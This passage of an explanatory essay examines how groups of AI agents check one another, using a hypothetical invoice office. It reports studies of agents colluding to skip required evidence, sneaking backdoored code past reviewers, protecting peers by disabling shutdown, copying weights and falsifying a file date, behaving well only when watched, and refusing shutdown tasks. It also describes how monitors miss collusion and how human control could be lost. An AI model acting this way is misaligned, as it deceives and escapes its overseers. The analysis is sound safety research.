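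But the reviewers could agree on something else that is easy to see. Suppose they approve every even-numbered invoice and flag every odd-numbered one, without looking at any bank accounts. They always match, and since each approves half the invoices, the chance rate is only 50%. Each earns 0.5, about twenty times what they would earn by reviewing honestly.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness affects every method that uses only the members' reports and does not rely on knowing the statistics of what members see. Such a method cannot distinguish a group that reports what it was meant to judge from one that reports some irrelevant feature everyone can observe, so "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy." If judging takes effort and observing the irrelevant feature takes none,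 there is always some situation in which every member prefers to report the feature.

The theorem shows that such situations exist, but it doesn't show that reviewers will find them. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction, and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. AI agents may agree on an uninformative answer more easily than people who never meet. The groups in the naming game quickly settled on a letter when they were rewarded only for matching.

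### What a few outside checks change

Suppose the company goes back to paying 1 for a match, but an outsider now determines whether each payment in a random 5% sample is a violation. The outsider charges each reviewer 80 for a missed violation and 10 for a false alarm.

An honest reviewer misses a violation on 1% of payments and raises a false alarm on 9%. Its average charge on a checked payment is 0.01 × 80 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.70, or 0.05 × 1.70 = 0.085 averaged over all payments. A reviewer that approves everything misses every violation and pays an average of 0.05 × 0.10 × 80 = 0.40. One that flags everything raises a false alarm on every sound payment and pays an average of 0.05 × 0.90 × 10 = 0.45. Subtracting these charges from the earnings in the first table gives the new earnings.

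| The reviewer's own approach | Partner is honest | Partner approves everything | Partner flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines and reports honestly | **0.645** | **0.645** | 0.005 |
| Approves everything | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Flags everything | −0.27 | −0.45 | **0.55** |

Two honest reviewers now earn 0.645 each, more than they would by both approving everything (0.60) or both flagging everything (0.55). Honesty is stable, but approving everything is not, because either reviewer could gain 0.045 by switching to honesty. Flagging everything is still stable, because a reviewer that switches to honesty while its partner keeps flagging everything drops from 0.55 to almost nothing. In the invoice office, flagging everything is less dangerous than approving everything, because the company would soon hear that no suppliers were being paid, whereas an office that approves everything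 appears to run smoothly.

To test whether paying for agreement helped at all, Gao and colleagues then compared it with a simpler scheme, in which a reviewer receives a fixed amount per verdict that only the outside checks can change. If the outsider checks a share *p* of payments, honesty costs the reviewer 0.09 + 1.7*p* per payment and approving everything costs 8*p*. Honesty costs less than approving everything once *p* exceeds 0.09/6.3, or about 1.4%, and by then it also costs less than flagging everything.

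When reviewers are paid for agreeing, two reviewers prefer honesty to approving everything only if 0.73 − 1.7*p* is more than 1 − 8*p*, which requires checking about 4.3% of payments. Removing the trap in which both flag everything requires checking about 12.5%. Paying for agreement makes the outsider's job harder because the checks have to outweigh what reviewers gain by agreeing with each other. With fixed pay, agent 7's earnings do not depend on its partner, so honesty is its best choice whatever the partner does.

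Gao and colleagues proved that fixed pay makes honesty the most attractive choice with no more checks than any general peer-prediction method they knew of. Two of them had already used fixed pay for students grading one another's work in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well. The comparison assumes that the outside checker is unbiased and that the principal does not mind how much it pays out. The penalties must also be large enough to matter to the reviewer. If the charges in the example were a tenth as large, the outsider would have to check about 14% of payments rather than 1.4%.

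### Testing reviewers with planted violations

A random check takes a lot of work because someone has to find out the truth about each payment. Planted violations, like the money Ann took from her own till, avoid this work. Rahman points out that many organisations already use them. Airport security services add images of bombs to screeners' X-ray displays. Police departments in New York and Oakland ran integrity tests. In one, investigators dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, some employers mix images whose quality they already know into the work.

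His example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. If Friday always works, Robinson has no reason to watch him, but if Robinson doesn't watch, Friday has no reason to work. Occasionally telling Friday in secret to slack off solves this, because the owner pays Robinson only when his report matches what Friday was told to do.

Suppose the owner tells Friday to slack 5% of the time, and watching him takes effort worth 1 to Robinson. The owner pays Robinson 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting work, and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting slacking. If Robinson watches, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. He also earns 1 on average if he always reports work without looking (0.95 × 1.05) or always reports slacking (0.05 × 20). He therefore does equally well whether or not he watches, and slightly higher payments would make watching the better choice. If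 the owner arranged slacking only 1% of the time, the payment for catching it would have to rise to 100. The tests need not waste any work, because the owner could ask Friday to do something visible but harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

The invoice office could not copy this contract exactly. Robinson loses his pay if he reports slacking when the owner had told Friday to work. The equivalent rule in the office would penalise agent 7 for flagging an invoice that the company had not planted, even a real fraud. The company should instead score agent 7 only on invoices whose status it knows. Some of these must be sound, because an agent that flags everything would pass a test containing only fakes.

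The tests also stop working if reviewers can recognise them. The July agents spent days pooling clues about how OpenAI would score them, and reviewers with a shared message board could build up a description of the fakes in the same way. Members also can't easily run the tests themselves. Rahman notes that if Friday set the questions and paid Robinson, Friday would do better to ignore his own instruction, because Robinson's answer would then be wrong and Friday could keep the money.

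### When the reviewer and the reviewed make a deal

So far each reviewer has looked after its own interests. It might also make a deal with the agent it reviews. Say agent 4 would lose 5 if agent 7 flagged its payment, and agent 7 would earn 1 for flagging it. If agent 4 does agent 7 a favour worth between 1 and 5 in exchange for silence, both are better off. They would not need money for this, because they could approve each other's next payment instead.

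The company could raise agent 7's reward above 5 or have a third agent watch for deals, but the third agent can also make a deal with agent 7. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyses a line of guardians who have no ethical motives and each monitor the one before. Any two neighbours can agree to drop a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. In this model, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

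This bleak result depends on pessimistic assumptions. Hurwicz's intervenors, who refuse to act corruptly, would break the chain of deals. But closing the chain into a circle could make matters worse. If agents 4 and 7 review each other, each can reward the other's leniency and punish its honesty.

The company can use both an insider, who is likely to know more about the work, and an outsider, who has less to gain from a deal. Suppose an outside accountant checks 10% of payments at random and recognises only 70% of the frauds among them, while agent 7 would recognise 90%. If agent 7 must pay 80 whenever the accountant finds a fraud that agent 7 approved, then knowingly approving a fraud costs it 0.10 × 0.70 × 80 = 5.6 on average, which is more than the 5 that agent 4 could offer. So the accountant can make the deal unprofitable while knowing less than agent 7. However, if the accountant often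 mistakes sound payments for frauds, honest reviewers will pay heavy penalties for correct approvals.

Competition authorities also break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. They suggest giving AI agents a similar reason to report one another first. This requires somebody outside the group to receive the report, and penalties that the other agents cannot escape. Idowu and colleagues doubt that such penalties are easy to arrange, because a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it at almost no cost.

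### What counts as an incentive for a language model

AI agents do not earn wages, so it isn't obvious what the numbers in these examples stand for. The closest equivalent is training reward. During training, a program scores what a model does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company that uses a finished model has no control over this training, but it can give the agents instructions and tell them how their past verdicts turned out. The agents may also have dispositions that nobody in the office intended, such as a readiness to help whoever they work with.

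Peer prediction can supply a training reward where there is no ground truth, and researchers have begun to use it to evaluate and train language models. In some of their tests, peer-prediction scores measured a model's honesty better than direct judging by another model, especially when the judge was much weaker than the models it judged. This is promising for a principal whose agents know more than it does, but the uninformative equilibria remain, and models that make the same honest mistakes would still confirm one another's answers.

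#### Accurate feedback can teach the wrong lesson

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback and training reward in a game designed by Shi and colleagues. In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task, then judge the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept the work only after reading the complete log of how its partner did it. But the log runs to thousands of characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth and earn 10 points for each match.

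The partner's work was correct about 87% of the time, so an agent could expect 8.7 points for its verdict if it accepted without the log and 1.3 if it followed the rule. The agents followed the rule in the first round, but after a few rejections turned out to be "wrong", they wrote private notes that relaxed the rule and began to accept. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of rounds. Shi and colleagues found that this happened at some point in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

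All of this feedback was accurate, came from outside the pair and was based on ground truth. But it rewarded guessing the outcome, and the principal had asked for a verdict based on evidence. Luo and colleagues calculated that a penalty for accepting faulty work could correct this only if it was large enough. Reviewers have less reason to insist on evidence when the agents are better at their jobs, so the penalty must rise with the agents' accuracy. When 87% of the work is correct, the penalty for accepting faulty work must be more than 12 times the penalty for rejecting sound work. At 99%, it must be almost 200 times as large.

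Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. An agent lost a point for accepting without the log, even if the work was correct, and gained a point only for a correct verdict after the log had arrived. After 192 training runs of the game, pairs accepted without the log in 1% of rounds and did their own tasks about as well as before. They still accepted 92% of the time when the log did arrive, so they had not simply learned to reject. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

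This is good evidence that training can give a reviewer a reason to be strict that does not depend on its partner, but it covers only one game and a rule that a computer can check by comparing text. The training also used a check outside the agents' control, so the method still needs an outside check, but at an earlier stage.

#### A habit can outlast the reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a version of the same game to test what happens when the reward ends. Once pairs of agents had begun to accept each other's work, Cahyono told them there would be no more points. Pairs from the three models tested kept accepting each other's work in 56%, 97% and 100% of the later rounds. Pairs that had never received points did not do so once. Wiping both agents' memory stopped the behaviour completely.

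When one agent in a pair was replaced and the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, while the newcomer always rejected. If the reward continued, many newcomers soon learned to accept too. A 10-point penalty for breaking the rule had no clear effect by itself. When a message also named the violation, one model's acceptance rate fell from 83% to 19%, but the other two models stayed above 80%.

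"Collusion" is a harsh word for much of this, because the agents had a rule they could not satisfy and summaries that were usually right. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting everything read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They were apparently still able and willing to catch faults. This suggests that before the invoice office changes how it rewards reviewers, it should make sure they can get the evidence they are supposed to check. Cahyono chose pairs that had begun to collude fairly quickly, so his figures may overstate how persistent the habit is.

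#### Do models favour their peers?

The same reward affected models very differently. In the runs that Luo and colleagues compared, pairs of Gemma 4 31B agents accepted without the log in 14% of rounds, and pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did so in 85%. Some of the difference must come from the models themselves. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of scientific peer review, found that language-model reviewers in a ring sabotaged other researchers' work more than their payoffs could explain. Agents do not always favour their own group, though. In tests reported in *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents did not meaningfully favour code labelled as coming from their own company's model.

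Agents may also help each other without discussing it openly. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a secret channel but no instruction to collude. About 58% of the models tested then acted in a way that gained the pair an advantage, though the paper counted any advantage, however small. When other models judged the agents' messages, they found a marked increase in collusion in only about 11% of the models tested. A company that screened the invoice agents' conversations could miss most of the deals that show up in their payments.

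The experiment closest to the invoice office is in *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025), by Za, Panos and colleagues. They gave seven leading models an incentive to get code with a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, past other agents' review. They ran the 10-round simulation from 90 random starting points. Six of the models submitted impaired code in between 35% and 76% of attempts. GPT-5 mostly refused, and submitted impaired code in at most 10% of attempts.

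The agents could ask for particular reviewers. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families asked for another saboteur in 29% to 39% of requests, compared with 20% expected by chance. Za and colleagues treat this only as a possible sign of coordination, and most requests still went to honest reviewers. But even a modest preference can let more bad payments through. Suppose a saboteur approves every bad payment and an honest reviewer catches 90% of them. If the company assigns reviewers at random and a fifth are saboteurs, 28% of bad payments get through. If agent 4 picks its own reviewer and gets a saboteur 38.5% of the time, about 45% get through.

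## Correction: who can stop a member, and who answers for the outcome

A reviewer that notices a bad payment still needs a way to stop it. If agent 7 flags the £8,200 invoice and agent 4 pays it anyway, the company has an accurate record of the loss but still loses the money. Members can correct one another in several ways, which differ greatly in what they require.

| Correction | What it requires | In the invoice office |
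|---|---|---|
| Warning | A member willing to change its mind | Agent 7 tells agent 4 that the account number looks wrong |
| Veto | A point at which the action waits for approval | The bank receives nothing until agent 7 approves |
| Penalty | A cost that the member tries to avoid | Agent 4 gets a poor review and fewer invoices |
| Exclusion | Control over access, and a way to tell members apart | The other agents lock agent 4 out of the supplier file |
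| Shutdown | Control of the computer the member runs on | Agent 7 ends agent 4's run |
| Report to a person | Someone outside who reads it and can act | Agent 7 writes to the finance director |

A veto works even if agent 4 disagrees with it, because the payment has to wait. A penalty comes too late to stop the first fraudulent payment but may prevent the next. Exclusion fails if an agent can return under another name, as any of the July agents could have done on their message board. Shutdown is the most dangerous power to give to members, because an agent that can shut down a member for stealing can also shut down whichever member caught the theft. A report is useful only if someone outside the group can act on it, so a strictly self-monitoring collective cannot use this method.

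### Penalties among people

Boyd and Richerson showed that penalties can sustain a rule once nearly everyone imposes them. Economists have used public goods games to test whether people will pay to impose penalties. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a group project. Each token contributed pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

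If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others get 24 each. In the version with punishment, players then see what everyone contributed and can pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. If the three contributors buy five deductions between them, the free rider is left with 29, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. But each contributor would rather the other two paid for the deductions.

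In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported that people punish free riders even when they gain nothing by it. Cooperation flourished when players could punish each other but broke down otherwise. The threat of punishment alone immediately raised average contributions from slightly over half of what players had to nearly 60%.

Herrmann and colleagues then ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and players never learned who had punished them. Punishment helped a great deal in some cities and not at all in others, as these five show.

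| Students in | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other 5. The main reason for the contrast seems to be what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, in which a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as they did. It occurred in every city, and in some cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities where antisocial punishment was more common.

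Misdirected penalties were also linked to a larger change in contributions than well-aimed ones. Among groups that started from similar contributions, an extra point of average punishment for free riding was associated with about 0.5 more tokens contributed per player, while an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 1.3 to 2.2 fewer.

Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperative players. Players who were punished more in one round punished cooperative players more in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed a lot. Some may also have resented people who made them look stingy.

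Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people had less reason to trust the police and the courts, and where they were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal penalties work best alongside formal law enforcement and are a poor substitute for it. This weakens the argument that members should police themselves when no outside authority is available. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways.

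### Penalties among language models

Language models do not reliably reproduce the human finding that the option to punish raises contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game in which models of several sizes could pay to penalise one another. This option lowered their contributions in the final round by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size, whereas it raised people's by about 12 tokens.

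Agents that contributed more were punished more. The cause is unclear, which makes the problem hard to correct. Revenge does not seem to explain it, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. A company that let its invoice agents fine one another might find that its most careful reviewers were fined the most.

People who can choose often prefer a group with penalties to one without. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players chose to move to the group with penalties. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offers agents the same choice in every round. Those that join the group with penalties receive extra tokens, which they can spend on punishing or rewarding other members. The study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing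 before they answer, became free riders.

A plausible explanation is that agents who reason carefully about their own tokens decide to keep them and let others spend theirs on enforcement. If so, a company should not expect more capable reviewers to be more willing to correct their peers. However, tokens are the goal in these games, and an agent instructed to protect the company's money might reason just as carefully and decide to veto.

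Both experiments also gave every agent the same power to punish, but in most organisations some members have more power than others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* sets up a game in which agents can compete for power, with managers, elections and different levels of openness about who has punished whom.

### Members that protect one another

If the company replaces any agent whose score falls too low, an honest review by agent 7 could get agent 4 switched off as well as stop a payment. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, tested how models behave in agent 7's position.

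The researchers gave a model, which they called the critic, two tasks at a fictional AI company. In the first, it scored 20 answers attributed to another model, which the company would shut down if the score was low. The researchers had written the answers so that they deserved to fail. In the second, the critic moved files off a server that was about to close, with instructions to take only those updated in 2025 or later. One file, dated 2024, contained the other model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

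The critic also had a record of how well the two models had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. It was never instructed to protect the other model.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study in which all eight models protected other AI models at least sometimes. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and once changed the date on the file so that it met the rule. Models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though less often. Most models were more protective of themselves when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer, compared with 1% without one.

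Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut a peer down, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. This is still a failure to do the job, but a company that sees a refusal can give the review to someone else, which it would have no reason to do if it believed an inflated score.

#### Objections and a replication

Some critics think the results reflect how the researchers built the test. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the models may have recognised a simulation. Google DeepMind had also found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came mostly from prompts that stressed the task's importance, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that wording. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such wording. The team also repeated the file tasks in two tools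 that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights, though the researchers had invented the situation there too.

Others object to the name because it suggests loyalty. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thinks it more likely that "models are just doing weird things". Potter answered that the name describes an outcome and makes no claim about motive. The outcome is enough to worry the invoice company, because agent 7's inflated score keeps agent 4 at work whether agent 7 acts out of habit or friendship.

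*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a partial replication with five of the models. Most of the trends held up, including stronger protection for more trusted peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash, its results had changed too, possibly because Google had updated it. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would do today.

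The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. That counts against the idea that AI systems favor their own kind. The models may have learned from human writing not to get a colleague fired, or they may have applied their safety training about avoiding harm too broadly.

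The models often departed from their instructions even after identifying the conflict in their reasoning. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict and a justification for going ahead, as classified by another model. If a reviewer behaves this way, reminding it of the rule may achieve little.

Training may also change how a model protects its peers without making it do so less. The researchers tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training and added up the rates of four kinds of misconduct. Copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, so a developer that checked only for that would have thought the problem was nearly solved. But the total barely changed, from 16.3% to 15.1%, and the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

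The company could avoid some of this by not telling agent 7 what happens to agents with low scores. It would also have to restrict agent 7's access to files, because in one version of the experiment the critics learned about their peers from company documents they came across during the task.

### When the dissenter is right

The same group can protect a member that is wrong and punish agent 2 for correctly blocking changed account numbers after the other nine have come to accept them. Agent 2 cannot win a vote, but it could still stop the payment with a veto or report it to a person, since either takes only one member. However, one mistaken or malicious agent could also use these powers to hold up every payment or flood the finance director with complaints.

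*How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) considers whistleblowing and "civic reminders" as ways to control groups of agents. Krishnan attributes the July incident to agents that ran without their usual guardrails, looked for unsanctioned ways to earn reward, and were gullible towards one another. If gullibility was a large part of the problem, a civic reminder of their wider duties might help by giving agents something to weigh against their peers' messages. But a gullible agent might stop following the reminder as soon as a peer wrote "GO". The value of such measures depends on how often they lead to true reports, how often they lead to false ones, and whether they still work after a long conversation with persuasive peers.

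Even rare whistleblowers can be useful in a large group. At most about one July agent in 200 considered alerting a human, and none did. If each of the 700 attackers had sent a report with an independent probability of 1 in 200, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%. With ten agents, it would have been only about 5%. False reports also increase with the size of the group. If one agent in 200 raised a false alarm, a company running 40,000 agents would have about 200 to investigate.

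The agents' decisions to report are unlikely to be independent, though. They may share reasons for keeping quiet, or each may expect another to speak. Game theorists call the second problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose sending a report lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and every agent's payoff rises by 4 if at least one of them reports. An agent is indifferent between reporting and keeping quiet when the chance that all the others stay silent is 1/4.

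With two agents, each therefore stays silent 25% of the time, so nobody reports in 0.25², or about 6%, of cases. With ten agents, the chance that the other nine all stay silent must be 25%, so each stays silent 86% of the time. Nobody then reports in about 21% of cases, more than three times as often as with two agents.

The company could reduce this problem by making one named agent responsible for reporting, so that it cannot leave the job to the others, but the company would then depend heavily on that agent. The company could also make reports so easy to send that agents have no reason to wait for someone else, and accept more false alarms.

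### Counting who could have prevented the harm

After an accident, people often feel that somebody should have stopped it. A company can check in advance that at least *k* members could each stop one, whatever the others do. Mohsen and Naumov study this property, which is called peer *k*-oversight.

The main example has three lakes and six factories. The factories take turns in numerical order, and each must dump one load of a pollutant into one of two lakes.

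| Factories | Lakes they can use |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | A or B |
| 2 and 5 | B or C |
| 3 and 6 | C or A |

Four of the six factories can dump in each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four do. If a single AI agent decides for all six factories, the process has one-oversight. The agent can always save the fish by spreading the loads evenly, but nobody can stop it if it does not.

Now suppose three agents share the work. Red decides for factories 1 and 4, Amber for 2 and 5, and Green for 3 and 6. Only two of the first three factories can reach any given lake, so after three turns either each lake has one load, or one lake has two and another has one. In the first case the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach each lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads.

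In the second case, say lake A has two loads. The fish there die only if factories 4 and 6 both use lake A as well. Red alone can prevent this by sending factory 4's load to lake B, and Green alone can prevent it by sending factory 6's load to lake C. The same reasoning applies to lakes B and C. The arrangement therefore has two-oversight, because whenever fish die, two different agents could each have saved them.

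Two agents are enough for this. Pink decides for factories 1 to 3 and Purple for factories 4 to 6. If Pink puts one load in each lake, Purple can add at most two to any of them, so no lake gets four. Purple can also save the fish by putting one load in each lake, whatever Pink has done.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if some way of dividing decisions among agents gives *k*-oversight, then *k* agents are enough to achieve it. Fewer than *k* are never enough if harm is possible.

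The proof gives each point in the process a number, which can be thought of as the number of safeguards remaining. It is at least *k* at the start and zero once the harm has happened. Each decision can use up at most one safeguard, and at every point there is an option that uses up none. Agent 1 takes all the decisions at points where one safeguard remains, agent 2 those where two remain, and so on up to agent *k*. If the harm happens, the number must have fallen from *k* to zero one step at a time, so every agent made at least one decision that used up a safeguard and could have refused to. Mohsen and Naumov also give a fast algorithm for finding such an arrangement or establishing that none exists.

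In the invoice office, then, the number of agents matters less than what each can block. Suppose a new account number takes effect only if agent 7 approves it, and the payment goes out only if agent 3 releases it. Agents 4, 7 and 3 could then each prevent the fraud. Seven more agents that could only comment would add no oversight in this sense.

#### Being able to prevent harm is not enough

To use its power, an agent must know what is happening. When Red decides for factory 4, it has to know that lake A already holds two loads. If the record leaves out factory 3's turn, Red may send the fatal load without realising it. Pink and Purple can each spread their own three loads evenly without knowing what the other did. The two arrangements have the same *k*, but the one with Pink and Purple still works if the record is incomplete.

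The agent must also recognise the outcome as harmful. If agents 4, 7 and 3 all misread "the account on file" in the same way, the fraudster gets the money even though the payment has three-oversight. An agent may also recognise the harm but prefer not to act, like the critics that put a peer's survival ahead of an honest score. Peer oversight is a count of opportunities to prevent harm, and agents that are all copies of one model may miss every opportunity for the same reason.

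### When everyone agreed and nobody gave permission

Sometimes no member could have been sure of preventing the harm. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with a smaller example that has only factories 1 to 3, and in which two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake. Factory 1 uses lake A and factory 2 uses lake C. Factory 3 can reach only those two lakes, so fish die whatever it does. Factory 2 could have chosen lake B, but factory 3 might then have used lake A and killed the fish there. No factory could have guaranteed a good outcome at any point, and Mohsen and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. The gap disappears if one company controls factories 2 and 3, because that company can always use the two lakes that factory 1 did not.

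In the invoice office, by contrast, several agents may each be able to stop a payment but rely on the others' agreement instead. Agent 4 changes the account number because agent 7 will check it. Agent 7 approves the change because agent 4 has already updated the file, presumably for a reason. Agent 3 releases the money because two colleagues have approved it. All three are responsible by Mohsen and Naumov's definition, but none treats the decision as its own.

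Each approval makes the next one easier and gives an agent with doubts more colleagues to defer to. A group can even treat silence as approval, as the July agent did when it allowed forty seconds for a veto. The veto that stopped the email to a researcher had a better result, but there too the agents settled a question that none of them had the authority to decide.

A permission is valid only if it can be traced back to the company. If agent 3 cites agent 7 for its permission, and agent 7 cites agent 4, then agent 4 must be able to point to something the company said. If agent 4 can only cite agent 7, the permission has no valid source, and it still wouldn't have one if all ten agents cited one another.

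The company could therefore require every agent that changes an account number to name the instruction that allows it, and require the reviewer to check that instruction instead of asking whether the others agreed. Agents could still cite the wrong instruction or misread the right one, but someone could then find the error and see which agent made it.

Finding that agent does not recover the money, because Agent 4 cannot repay £8,200. If the company replaces it with a copy of the same model, the copy may well make the same decision. Somebody at the company has to explain the loss to its owners and change how the office works, but blaming that person for a payment they could not have stopped is hardly fair.

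## How mutual checking could end in a loss of human control

An employee who could not have stopped a bad payment of £8,200 has lost control of that money. Researchers who worry about groups of AI agents are concerned about a larger loss of control, in which nobody outside the group can stop the agents or undo what they have done. A company, or a whole society, could reach that point in five steps without ever deciding to.

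| Step | In the invoice office | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over the checking | Agent 7 approves payments that a clerk used to approve | Already common among programmers |
| They lose the attention, information and skill to check | The clerk leaves, and nobody else knows the suppliers | Good for attention and information, early for skill |
| The group controls the records and the means of correction | The agents keep the only payment log and hold the passwords | Parts of it happened in July 2026 |
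| The group's standard departs from the principal's | A genuine-looking e-mail is enough to change an account number | Small experiments, and the July incident |
| Going back becomes too costly or impossible | The company cannot pay anyone without the agents | Mostly conjecture |

Each of the five steps makes the next more likely, so all five are more likely to happen than if they were independent. Five independent steps with even odds would all happen about 3% of the time. Even so, the worst outcome requires all five, so people have several chances to prevent it.

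### Handing over approvals

Programmers have gone furthest with the first step. A coding agent used to ask its user for approval before running a risky command. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting a second model answer instead.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a model reviews an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The reviewing model allowed 713 and blocked 7. The agent found a safer method in 4 of the blocked cases and asked a person about the other 3, whereas previously the user would have been asked about all 720.

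This is less reckless than it sounds, given how people were answering the 720 requests. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

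Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that allows or blocks each command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier did equally well throughout.

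The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had caught only 6 of those. Having a tester review the commands the classifier approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who clicks "approve" after a model has approved may add almost no protection.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working on somebody else's project, where a mistake would harm them little. They might have checked their own files more carefully. Anthropic also reports that, in real use, serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the sessions, and people may prefer to approve commands by hand when the work is risky. The experiment is better evidence, and the gap it found is too large to be explained by the testers' boredom alone.

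Users still exercise some judgement. They reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. They seem to pay attention when they are asked infrequently and the question is worth answering.

Handing checks from people to AIs can be a sensible first step, and may well prevent harm today. It also saves a lot of time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says the company's agent now works nine times as long between interruptions, and that human review "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

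Neither product is a self-monitoring collective, because users can take back the approvals and both companies can inspect and change the reviewing model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its aims, because a scheming agent could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

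### Losing the ability to check

People who hand over checking to AIs may find it hard to take back. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which a machine takes over the routine work that kept its operator in practice and leaves the operator the rare, difficult cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

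The fall from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions fits this claim, but it shows fatigue or boredom within a single session, and a tester might be fully alert again the next morning. People lose skills more slowly, and evidence about that is harder to find.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports 2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers that show how people lose information. One took quite a while to work out how to change a font size because an agent had written the code. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. Others relied on tests, sometimes ones the agent had written. One developer asked two agents the same question and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak reassurance if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

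Some people trusted the agents most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

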